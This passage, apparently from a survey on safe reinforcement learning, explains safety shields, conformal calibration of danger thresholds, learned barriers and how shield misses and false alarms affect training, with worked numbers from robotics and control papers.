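Checking the policy only near known dangers takes less computation during training. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) does this with rules, each pairing a small region around an unsafe situation with an action the policy must not choose there. The violation value is the share of the region where the policy chooses that action.

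For example, suppose the car has a speed of 2 and its distance to the wall can be any number. Accelerating requires six free cells, so a rule could forbid accelerating when the distance is between 3 and 5 cells. If the policy accelerates whenever it has more than 4.5 free cells, it breaks the rule in a quarter of that range, and the violation value is 0.25. This value also accounts for states around the ones the agent visited, while an ordinary cost reflects only what happened in the visited states.

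Verification can compute the value with a guarantee, but it is too slow to repeat throughout training. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore estimates the value by testing the policy at random points in each region, and subtracts the estimate from the reward during training. An estimate of zero does not prove that there are no violations, because the random points can all miss a small one.

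Even an exact value of zero shows only that the policy avoids the listed actions in the listed regions. The regions may also be wrong. For example, if the car's rule extended to 7 free cells, it would penalise accelerating between 6 and 7, even though accelerating there is safe.

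## Statistical calibration on held-out data

Checking a barrier by computer requires a network simple enough to analyse and usually a formula for the dynamics, but statistical calibration requires neither. The designer runs a trained classifier on labelled examples held out from training and uses its scores to decide when the shield should refuse an action. The resulting guarantee holds for a network of any size, but it allows the shield to miss some unsafe actions and covers only situations like those in the examples.

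### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a classifier gives every state-action pair a danger score. The designer collects n unsafe pairs that played no part in training and chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of a miss. Conformal calibration then has three steps:

1. Compute k = ⌊δ(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
2. Take the k-th smallest of the n danger scores as the threshold.
3. Refuse every pair whose score is at or above the threshold.

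With n = 199 and δ = 0.05, k is 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score.

This works because a new unsafe pair brings the total to 200 scores and, if it comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. The shield misses the pair only if its score is below the threshold, in which case at most nine other scores are lower and the new score is among the ten lowest. The chance of this is 10/200, or 5%. In general it is k/(n + 1), which is at most δ, and ties between scores can only lower it.

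Since k must be at least 1, the designer needs at least 1/δ − 1 unsafe pairs, or 999 for δ = 0.001. With exactly 999, the threshold is the lowest score of any recorded unsafe pair, so a single outlier can make the shield refuse many safe actions. These pairs usually come from a simulator, because collecting each one means letting the agent take an unsafe action.

The bound limits the share of unsafe actions that the shield accepts, not the share of accepted actions that are unsafe. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are unsafe, and the shield accepts 5% of the unsafe ones and rejects 80% of the safe ones. It accepts 5 unsafe and 180 safe actions, so 2.7% of the accepted actions are unsafe. If 500 of the proposed actions are unsafe, it accepts 25 unsafe and 100 safe actions, and the share rises to 20%.

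### An average over calibration sets

The rank argument requires the n + 1 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. This holds if the pairs are independent draws from one distribution and the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the pairs. It fails if the 199 pairs come from the last moments before five crashes, because pairs from the same crash resemble each other more than they resemble a pair from a new crash. It also fails if the designer tries several classifiers on the calibration pairs and keeps the one that looks best.

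Even with exchangeable scores, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn, but a shield uses only one of them. If that set happens to contain few low-scoring unsafe pairs, the threshold is too high.

For n = 199 and k = 10, the miss rate of a particular threshold follows a beta distribution if there are no ties. About 46% of calibration sets give a miss rate above 5%, and 90% give one between 2.7% and 7.8%.

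A designer who wants confidence in one particular threshold has to set it lower. Taking the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth gives at least 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 5%. Having the same confidence that the miss rate is no more than 0.1% requires 2,995 unsafe pairs instead of 999, by the earlier formula for clean trials.

### A poor classifier pays in false alarms

The proof does not depend on how good the score is. A random score meets the 5% limit because the shield then refuses 95% of both safe and unsafe actions. A better classifier has the same bound on missed unsafe actions but refuses fewer safe ones.

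*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a robot arm that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle is either empty or full of rice, which the robot must not spill. Before each movement, a world model (a learned model that predicts future observations) estimates the probability of a spill. One world model uses only a camera, and the other also uses a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

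The camera can't show whether the bottle is full. Before calibration, the camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The researchers recorded 50 spills and calibrated both models to miss 12% of spills. After calibration, the shield with the camera-only model had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the shield with the other model only had to refuse movements at 24% or more.

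| Bottle | Allowed to pour, camera only | Allowed to pour, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Empty | 9 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both shields missed 14% of the spills, which is close to the target, but with 50 trials the 95% confidence interval is 6% to 27%. The lack of a touch sensor affected the results only with the empty bottle, where pouring is harmless.

### Measuring what an encoder leaves out

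In systems like this one, a neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent, which is all the shield receives. If a safe situation and an unsafe one have the same latent, the shield must treat an action the same way in both. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many false alarms this can cause.

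Latents are continuous, so two recorded transitions almost never share one exactly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Here is a small example:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

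Cells B and C contain unsafe transitions, so the overlap is (50 + 10)/100 = 60%.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter can refuse if it makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe transition in the data. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe transitions. The filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, including the aⱼ safe transitions in it. The sum of aⱼ over these cells, divided by the total number of safe transitions, is the overlap. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches this minimum.

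This minimum can fall sharply if the filter is allowed to miss a few unsafe transitions. In the example, accepting the single unsafe transition in cell B cuts false alarms from 60% to 10%. The overlap also depends on cell size, ranging from 100% with a single cell to 0% with a separate cell for every transition. It is therefore useful only for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells.

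### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block appears only in the camera images, while separate sensors measure the ball's position and speed. Each action consists of five pushes. If the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards, even if another manoeuvre would have avoided the contact.

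The three encoders differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The first belongs to a world model that trained without safety labels. Only the classifier on top of it uses them.
- The second belongs to a world model that also trained to predict the safety labels.
- The third is a separate safety encoder that trained only on the safety labels, next to the unchanged world model.

The data were 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of them unsafe. For calibration, the researchers took one unsafe action from each of 598 held-out episodes, which avoids similar pairs from the same crash. With δ = 0.02, k is ⌊0.02 × 599⌋ = 11.

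They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so that the same action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The last column shows how often the filter classified the action correctly in both scenes.

| Encoder | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Safe actions refused | Scene pairs decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
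| World model without labels | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 0% |
| World model with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 10% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 86% |

All three filters missed about 2% of unsafe actions, as the theorem predicts, but the one with the separate encoder raised about half as many false alarms. The separate encoder was also clearly the best by overlap, and remained so when the researchers halved or doubled the number of groups of latents. The other two encoders were close and swapped ranks. The overlap doesn't predict a trained classifier's false alarms because the classifier can tell transitions apart within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than the 96% implied by the overlap.

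The first filter met the 2% limit overall but missed 15.3% of the unsafe actions that the block caused. Most unsafe actions involve walls, and the filter missed few enough of those to keep the overall rate within the limit. The block was in the images, but the encoder had dropped it, so the filter gave the same answer in both scenes of every pair. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of 116.

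The advantage of the separate encoder depends on how strict the limit is. At δ = 0.002, the three filters rejected 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions, in the order of the table. At δ = 0.2, all three rejected about 4%.

Finally, the researchers ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. The goal was reachable in 109 of them, and the first two columns of results cover those episodes. "Stopped" means that the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

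| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| World model without labels | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| True position of ball and block | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer contacts. It hit walls more often than with the other two encoders, but those stopped the ball in most episodes. The 2% limit doesn't cover this experiment because the calibration used random actions, and a planner proposes different ones. Mootz and colleagues name this as future work. They also tested only one maze and trained each of the two world models only once, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

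### Lowering a learned value by a margin

The same method can correct a barrier that scores states. A state's reachability value is the smallest future safety margin under the safest behaviour, like He and colleagues' score q for a state-action pair. A network that learns this value can overestimate it and so miss unsafe states.

Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, trained such a network for three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. They then simulated the learned safe policy from three million starting states and compared each predicted value with the smallest margin in that simulation. They computed a correction from the differences and subtracted it from the value of every state. The correction is large enough that a starting state whose corrected value is still positive is unsafe with probability less than ε, where ε was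 between 0.5% and 1.5%.

This guarantee limits the share of accepted states that are unsafe, whereas the danger-score threshold limits the share of unsafe pairs that the shield accepts. It means that the learned safe policy would probably avoid a collision from an accepted starting state, but it does not cover an agent that acts differently from that policy.

The researchers tested the barrier as a filter for a simple controller. A higher decay rate, like a higher α in the earlier barrier condition, lets the cars drive closer together. The percentages are shares of all starting states tested.

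| Decay rate | Misses, uncorrected | Misses, corrected | False alarms, uncorrected | False alarms, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |

The correction removed every miss but added seven to nine false alarms for each one removed. It added so many because it uses one number for all states. A large error in one region therefore lowers the value everywhere, even where the network was accurate.

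*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) calibrates the barrier conditions themselves by computing a separate margin for each condition from held-out states and retraining the barrier with these margins. Its theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that each condition holds up to its margin in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the states. But the induction proof for a barrier requires the third condition to hold in every state, so the guarantee covers a randomly drawn state and not a whole run.

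### Calibrating the switch to a backup policy

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use calibration first for states and then for whole runs. They test the method on a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another comes towards it. An ordinary controller drives the car forward and ignores the other vehicles. A learned backup policy takes over when the next state looks too dangerous.

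For the first stage, they took 10,000 states from recorded runs, followed the backup policy from each, and measured how far the learned value overestimated the result. They chose a margin that covers 94% of these errors. The backup policy takes over when the predicted value of the next state, minus this margin, is zero or less.

The researchers trained five value networks, each with its own backup policy and margin, and tested each one in 50 runs. Without a filter, 46% of runs ended in a collision or off the road. With a single network as the filter, between 2% and 22% did, and the network with the largest margin had the highest rate. Its backup policy took over earlier, often in states unlike those it had trained on, and the researchers think it drove badly there. A larger margin therefore improves safety only if the backup policy can drive safely in the states where it takes over.

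They also combined the five networks into an ensemble. The ordinary controller keeps control if at least one network still rates the next state as safe after subtracting its margin. This rule weakens the first-stage guarantee, since a large enough overestimate by one network can make an unsafe state pass as safe. Each network has a 6% chance of an error larger than its margin, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 30%.

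The ensemble failed in 4% of runs, or 6% with a variant that keeps the same backup policy until the danger has passed. Tabbara and colleagues describe the ensemble as matching the best single network, but that network failed in only 2%. The difference is one run out of 50, which is too small to show which is better. The ensemble's practical advantage is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance which network is bad.

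### When calibration changes the data

Tabbara and colleagues recorded their calibration states with a margin of zero. Once the margin is in place, the car switches earlier and visits different states, so the calibration states may no longer be representative.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) describes a severe failure in a system that must keep its position x at 0 or above. The designer models x as changing at rate u, where u is the control input. The true rate is −(1 + x)u, so the control moves x in the opposite direction from the model's prediction.

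The calibration runs all use u = −0.3, which moves the system away from danger, so every run is safe. In 90% of runs lasting 2 seconds, the model error never exceeds 1.34. The designer builds this margin into a barrier filter, which then requires u ≥ 1.34 − 0.5x because the model predicts that this input will push x up. The input actually pushes x down. With the filter, the model error rises to at least 2.5 at the start of every run, and every run ends in failure.

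Their remedy is to change the margin in stages and collect new runs after each change. Each new margin includes an allowance for any growth in model error that the change of controller could cause. The next controller then keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of runs safe with a chosen confidence, where α is the tolerated failure rate. The designer needs to know how sensitive the system is to changes in control, and the computed allowance grows exponentially with run length.

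*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) draws the same conclusion for adaptive cruise control. Calibration over whole episodes requires a frozen filter. If the result is used to change the filter, the new filter needs fresh calibration or another bound. Other methods, such as the one in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjust the threshold during use but bound only a long-run average.

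### Certifying whole runs

The second stage of Tabbara and colleagues' method avoids this problem. They freeze the complete system, including its margins, run it from N new random starting states, and count the k runs that fail. By their theorem, the probability that a future run is safe follows a beta distribution with mean (N − k)/(N + 1).

The proof sets the error level after k is observed, which the conformal theorem doesn't allow. The lower limits of the distribution are still valid because they equal those of the standard Clopper–Pearson method. With no failures, the limit reduces to the earlier formula for that case. For the ensemble's two failures in 50 runs, the 95% upper bound on the chance of failure is 12%.

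This guarantee covers a whole run, including every switch between the controllers. A limit on misses for each action or state doesn't, because misses can add up over a run. But a certificate for whole runs can't show which action caused a failure, and it is no longer valid once the policy, the margin or the distribution of starting states changes.

### Barriers fitted to sampled runs

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use complete runs to fit a barrier and to decide what the agent should practise next. They label each run as a whole safe or unsafe, so the safety rule can apply to a sequence of states, such as a limit on average speed.

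An encoder compresses each camera image into a latent vector. The method then fits two barriers, each a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. The strict barrier starts from the initial states and grows outwards through states from safe runs, which gives a lower safe set. The generous barrier starts with nearly everything and shrinks inwards, which gives an upper safe set that contains the lower one. The method tentatively labels states between the two sets as unsafe. The agent trains further from starting states that are likely to lead to these states, and the method then refits both barriers.

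To attach a risk to a barrier with d adjustable numbers, they run the policy N times and count k violations. With confidence 1 − β, their formula limits the probability of a violation to

(k + d − 1 + √(2(k + d − 1) ln(1/β)))/N.

This formula is too optimistic. With no violations and one adjustable number, it gives a risk of exactly zero after any number of runs. The theorem they derive it from gives 0.7% for 1,000 runs and β = 0.001, which agrees with the formula for clean trials. With 50 violations in 1,000 runs and 11 adjustable numbers, the formula gives 8.9%, while the theorem gives about 13.5%.

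Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on the four-legged robot Ant and on a cart with a pole, using 1,000 runs and β = 0.001. The table shows their reported lower and upper risk estimates.

| Task | After first training | After ordinary further training | After training on tentatively unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11–41% | 20–45% | 9–18% |
| Cart with pole | 21–48% | 21–43% | 10–15% |

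The targeted training narrowed the range on both tasks and earned more reward than ordinary further training. The closest competitor, a method that trains against increasingly difficult disturbances, had ranges of 9–24% on Ant and 10–19% on the cart. Because of the error in the formula, these figures are more useful for comparing training methods than as guarantees. Even if they were accurate, an upper estimate of 15% or 18% would allow about one unsafe run in six.

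## How classification errors affect the learned policy

How often a shielded agent fails depends on the policy it learns as well as the shield's miss rate. The agent trains with the shield in place, and its policy determines which actions it proposes and therefore which of the shield's mistakes it encounters.

### Training behind a perfect shield

In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that an agent can train behind a perfect shield without ever failing and still earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. They treat the shield as part of the environment. The agent can propose any action, the shield passes it on or replaces it, and the agent observes the resulting reward and next state.

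The theorem assumes that

- every episode starts in a viable state,
- the dynamics, the rewards and the shield don't change over time,
- rewards are bounded and discounted,
- the shield outputs only safe actions and never changes a safe one.

It has three conclusions:

1. The agent never fails during training, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges behind the shield.
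3. If the learned policy is within ε of the best value achievable behind the shield, then the policy and shield together are within ε of the best policy that never fails.

The first conclusion follows by the usual induction, and the second holds because the environment with the shield inside it is just another Markov decision process. The car at (4, 2) illustrates the third. If the shield replaces accelerating with holding speed, the agent's three proposals lead to braking, holding and holding, so the best of them is the same as the best of the two safe actions, braking and holding. The same holds in every state, because a perfect shield can output every safe action and nothing else. The Bellman equation for the best value is therefore the same for the shielded agent as for an agent restricted to safe actions. With discounting, that equation has only one solution, so the two agents have the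 same best values.

The theorem's comparison is with the best safe policy, and a policy that sometimes crashes might earn more reward. The theorem also doesn't bound the learning time. Conditions that an algorithm needs for convergence, such as trying every action often enough, must still hold when the shield is active. The shield must also remain active after training, because the learned policy may still choose to accelerate at (4, 2), since it isn't penalized for doing so.

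### Two imperfect shields in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small robot car drives to a target between four pillars inside a walled square. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the walls. The car receives 72 sensor readings in the first task and 40 in the second, too many to compute a perfect shield. The researchers therefore trained a backup policy and a safety value function in the simulator and built two approximate shields from them:

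- The value shield accepts an action if the learned value is high enough.
- The rollout shield simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and accepts it only if the car safely slows almost to a stop.

A stopped car is safe, so the rollout shield has no misses as long as its simulation is exact. The comparison methods were CPO and SAC, and SAC's episodes ended at the first violation. Each method had five training runs of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

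| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout shield | 0 | 0 | Equal to SAC on Goal, highest on Circle |
| Value shield | Fewer than SAC and CPO | Fewer than SAC and CPO | Similar to SAC on both |
| SAC | Second most | Most | Similar to the value shield on both |
| CPO | Most | Second most | Much lower on both within these budgets |

The rollout shield thus had no violations in 500,000 steps on Goal and 750,000 on Circle. The agent using it also learned fastest on Circle, probably because the shield removed the many high-speed attempts that would have ended at the wall.

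These results are consistent with the theorem but don't test it strictly, because neither shield is perfect. The rollout shield blocks a safe action whenever the learned backup policy can't stop the car in time, even if another policy could. The backup policy had also trained for two million steps before the task training, 20 times the budget for Goal, and the violation counts cover only the task training. For the value shield, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept the one with the best reward and fewest violations, which biases the results somewhat in its favor. It still allowed some violations on both tasks.

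### How misses add up

If the shield's replacement actions are always safe, an agent can leave the set of viable states only by proposing an unsafe action that the shield accepts. Let δ be the highest probability that the shield accepts an unsafe proposal, such as the level set by conformal calibration. Let qₜ be the probability that at step t the agent is still in a viable state and proposes an unsafe action. The probability of leaving the viable set at that step is then at most qₜδ.

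The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Over T steps, therefore,

P(leaving the viable set) ≤ q₁δ + q₂δ + … = Tqδ,

where q is the average of the qₜ, or the expected share of steps with an unsafe proposal. The bound holds even if misses tend to occur together. The table uses δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, and adds the actual probability for the case where every step is independent.

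| Unsafe proposals q | Bound Tqδ | Probability if steps are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 50% | 5 | 99% |

At q = 10% the bound reaches 1, and beyond that it gives no information. The last column shows that the problem isn't only a loose bound: a shield that catches 99% of unsafe actions gives almost no protection over 1,000 steps to an agent that proposes one at every other step. To bring the bound down to 1% at q = 5%, δ would have to be 0.0002, and calibrating to that level takes at least 4,999 unsafe examples. (If the shield deliberately tolerates a small risk at each action, that risk accumulates as well, even without misses.)

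The agent's policy affects the shield's miss rate, δ, as well as q, the probability that the agent proposes an unsafe action at a given step. Suppose the unsafe pairs in the calibration data fall into 100 equally common kinds, and the shield always misses one kind and never misses the others. Its miss rate on that data is 1%. If the most rewarding route leads through the missed kind, a trained agent's unsafe proposals may all be of that kind, and the shield would then miss all of them. With q = 5%, the chance of completing 100 steps without an unsafe action would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

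Learning can push an agent towards unsafe actions that the shield fails to block, because the agent looks for the best action among all those the shield accepts. If an unsafe action earns a high reward and the resulting failure comes late or carries a small penalty, the agent learns to take it. A large penalty for failure discourages this, but the agent has to fail before it can learn from the penalty.

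A shield tested only with agents that act safely may therefore have undiscovered gaps. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested their shields with an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent may have learned to act safely and so attempt fewer unsafe actions. They computed the shields by dividing the states into cells and simulating from a few starting points in each, which can miss a dangerous outcome. In a task where the agent has to keep a ball bouncing, a shield based on two points per dimension allowed an unsafe run. With four or more points per dimension, the random agent had no unsafe runs in a million episodes, which puts its failure rate below about 5 in a million at 99% confidence.

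That figure applies to the random agent, which proposes many unsafe actions but may rarely reach the situations that a trained agent seeks out. A thorough test would use both agents.

### Reward and the edge of the safe set

Those situations often lie at the edge of the safe set. In the Circle task, driving faster earns more reward and brings the car closer to hitting the wall. Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control task rewards a car for following another as closely as possible. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig have a drone follow a figure eight that extends about 5% beyond the positions it may occupy, so perfect tracking would break the limits. Luo and Ma chose three of their four CRABS tasks because they share this property.

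Classification errors matter more when a policy operates near the boundary of the safe set. If a learned barrier is never off by more than Δ, it can misclassify only states whose true value is within Δ of zero. For example, suppose a car's barrier measures how many cells of room the car has beyond its stopping distance, and the learned value is off by at most one cell. The error can't hurt a driver who always keeps 20 cells in reserve. If the driver keeps none, an action that leaves the car one cell short of its stopping distance may look safe.

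None of these experiments measured whether trained shields make more errors near the edge. Oh and colleagues report the total number of violations, but not how close to the edge the value shield's errors were. The vehicle test by He and colleagues showed that a barrier's failures depend on the controller's route, but it did not show that the gaps were near the edge.

In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, one encoder dropped the block from the image, which suggests another source of error. Such errors have no fixed limit Δ, so they can occur far from the edge. In Safety Gymnasium, researchers could check where the errors fall by comparing the value shield's decisions with simulated rollouts and sorting the errors by distance from the edge.

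### What false alarms take away

A shield with false alarms but no misses keeps the agent safe, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies to it if "allowed" replaces "safe" in the proof. The agent then learns the best policy that the shield permits. The reward lost to false alarms is the difference between that policy's reward and the reward of the best safe policy.

Refusing safe actions can greatly reduce the agent's reward even if each refusal seems minor. In the car example, the barrier condition is h(s') ≥ ½h(s). The values of h are whole numbers, so from any state with h ≥ 1, the car may move only to states with h ≥ 1. A car that starts with h ≥ 1 therefore never reaches a state with h = 0. Every viable state with no free cells left has h = 0, so the car can never pull right up to the wall, although doing so at a speed of 1 is safe. If the reward is for parking there, the agent never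 earns it or finds out that it exists.

In extreme cases, the shield leaves no allowed action. Brorholt and colleagues saw this with a voltage converter. They obtained a working shield with cells 0.05 wide and two simulated points per dimension. With three or four points, the simulations found more possible outcomes, and the computation classed even the starting state as unsafe. This probably happened because a wide cell combines outcomes from different states, so the opponent in the safety game can make moves that no single state allows. Reducing the cell width to 0.02 solved the problem.

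*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a milder case. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first and loses if it runs into the other. A shield that blocked any action with more than a 1% risk of collision led to slightly lower training rewards than one with a 50% limit, when both also penalised blocked actions. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever the opponent was near, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

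A false alarm also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would correct it, whereas a miss can lead to a failure that becomes data for retraining the shield. Retraining on the agent's own experience therefore tends to remove misses and keep false alarms, so the shield may become stricter over time.

### A safety bound that depends on the critic

For a shield that learns alongside the agent, the size of its errors changes throughout training. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, bound the resulting harm by the error of the critic on which the shield relies. Their method, ProSh, limits the expected total cost, with later costs discounted. It gives the agent a risk budget, like the robust shield described earlier, but replaces the interval model with a learned critic that estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action. At each step it works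 as follows:

1. The agent proposes a random mix of actions and a budget for each one.
2. If a budget is below the critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
3. If the discounted average of these budgets fits within the current budget, the shield accepts the mix.
4. If it doesn't fit, the shield replaces part of the mix with the backup action, which the critic rates as the least costly, until the average fits. If even the backup action costs too much, the agent takes it anyway.

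Step 2 keeps the agent from understating the risk of an action. (The paper's formula for the implementation takes the smaller of the two budgets here and not the larger. This is probably a misprint, since it would let the agent evade the shield by claiming a tiny budget.)

Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all state-action pairs, x₀ the starting budget and γ the discount factor for costs. If x₀ is large enough to cover the critic's own estimate at the start, then

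expected cost ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the second term is 200Δ. For a budget of 10, the bound allows an expected cost of 20 if Δ = 0.05 and 11 if Δ = 0.005. The factor 1/(1 − γ) has the same role as T in the bound for misses, since small errors accumulate over roughly 100 steps. Unlike that bound, this one doesn't improve if the agent rarely proposes risky actions.

The bound holds throughout training, but the value of Δ is unknown during that time. Δ is the largest error over all state-action pairs, including those the agent never visits, and sampling can't establish it for a neural network. In a finite table, exact Q-learning with enough exploration brings Δ to zero. For the networks in the experiments, the theorem explains why a better critic makes the agent safer, but it doesn't give a numerical bound. The bound is also on expected cost, so individual runs may exceed it. The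 proof that the shield preserves optimal reward covers only deterministic environments.

ProSh improves its critic by letting the backup policy take over partway through some episodes. This supplies data on how well the agent can still avoid costs from states it actually visits. The table shows the results on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each. CPO and FOCOPS limit cost through their policy updates, and PPO-Saute is a cautious method that also tracks a safety budget.

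| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's cost | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Above CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Below PPO-Saute, which was also safe |
| Point Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a short initial period | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a short initial period | Very slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |
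| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, not in every run | Below CPO and FOCOPS |
| Car Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, not in every run | Slightly below CPO and FOCOPS |

CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on nearly every task, so ProSh usually gave up little reward for its lower cost. The early violations on the two Circle tasks are consistent with the bound, since an untrained critic has large errors.

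### Credit for a blocked action

When a shield blocks an action, what the learning algorithm records determines whether the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions, and therefore how large q is.

Suppose the car loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. At (4, 2), it has learned a value of −8 for braking and −6 for holding speed, while accelerating still has its initial value of 0. The car proposes to accelerate, but the shield makes it hold its speed. The table compares three ways to treat the proposal.

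| Treatment of the proposal | Value of accelerating | What the agent then prefers |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | Accelerating |
| Reward of the replacement | −6 | Accelerating or holding, equally |
| Reward of the replacement, minus a penalty of 10 | −16 | Holding |

All three agents act safely with a perfect shield. Without it, the first would crash and the second might. If rewards were positive, the first agent would avoid accelerating because that action's value, never updated from 0, would be the lowest, but this would be luck. Such luck is less likely with a neural network, which extrapolates from similar states. Accelerating is safe at (6, 2), so the network may well assign it a high value at (4, 2) too.

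Giving the proposed action the reward earned by its replacement matches the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which treats the shield as part of the environment. Penalizing blocked proposals need not reduce the best achievable reward either, because the agent can always propose the replacement itself, which has the same effect and avoids the penalty. If the shield is imperfect, the penalty also helps by lowering q, so the agent relies on the shield to catch fewer unsafe actions. But the penalty teaches the agent to avoid safe actions that the shield wrongly blocks, and the agent may keep avoiding them after someone corrects the shield.

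Researchers disagree about whether to record the action the agent proposed or the action that was executed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because the critic would otherwise attach outcomes to actions that the agent never took. Bejarano and colleagues point out that some algorithms, including PPO, can learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so they have to record the proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this as a choice between treating the shield as part of the policy and treating it as part of the environment. Both records are accurate, but a critic trained on proposals predicts what happens when the agent proposes an action behind this shield, so its predictions no longer apply without the shield.

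In the benchmark *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, adding a penalty worked best. Recording the executed action helped when the shield chose the closest safe action but hurt when it substituted a different one. The researchers suggest that a substitute is often an action the policy would rarely choose, which makes it poor training data for that policy.

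### Shielding during training or only afterwards

A designer can avoid the problem of credit by training the agent without a shield and adding one at the end. Brorholt and colleagues compared this with shielding from the start, which gave better results overall. In the cruise-control task, the average cost was 6,912 for an agent trained behind the shield and 11,371 for one that received it after training. The shield interrupted the way the second agent had learned to drive, which put the agent in situations where its choices no longer worked well.

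The researchers tried to repair this by choosing replacement actions that minimised cost. This lowered the average to 10,768, still 56% above the agent trained with the shield, and the shield intervened 29% more often. Most of the loss therefore came from the policy, not the replacement actions.

The advantage of training with the shield varies a lot between tasks. On Bejarano and colleagues' simulated drone, an agent that trained without a shield or penalties scored 200 out of 250 when run with the shield, and the best agent that trained with it scored 214. Penalising violations in unshielded training narrowed the gap to four points. In Snake, a simple agent that trained with the shield won 96 of 100 shielded games, against 54 for one that trained without it. For neural-network agents in the same game, the difference disappeared.

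Shielded training can also need less experience. With the shield, safe starting states and a penalty for corrections, the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a score of 200 than with standard training. But each step took about five times as long to compute because the shield planned 20 steps ahead. The saving in steps therefore matters most on a physical robot, where experience is harder to collect.

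### Taking the shield away

Some designers want to use a shield only during training, because it may be too slow for the robot's computer or need measurements that are unavailable after deployment. This works only if the agent has learned to act safely without the shield.

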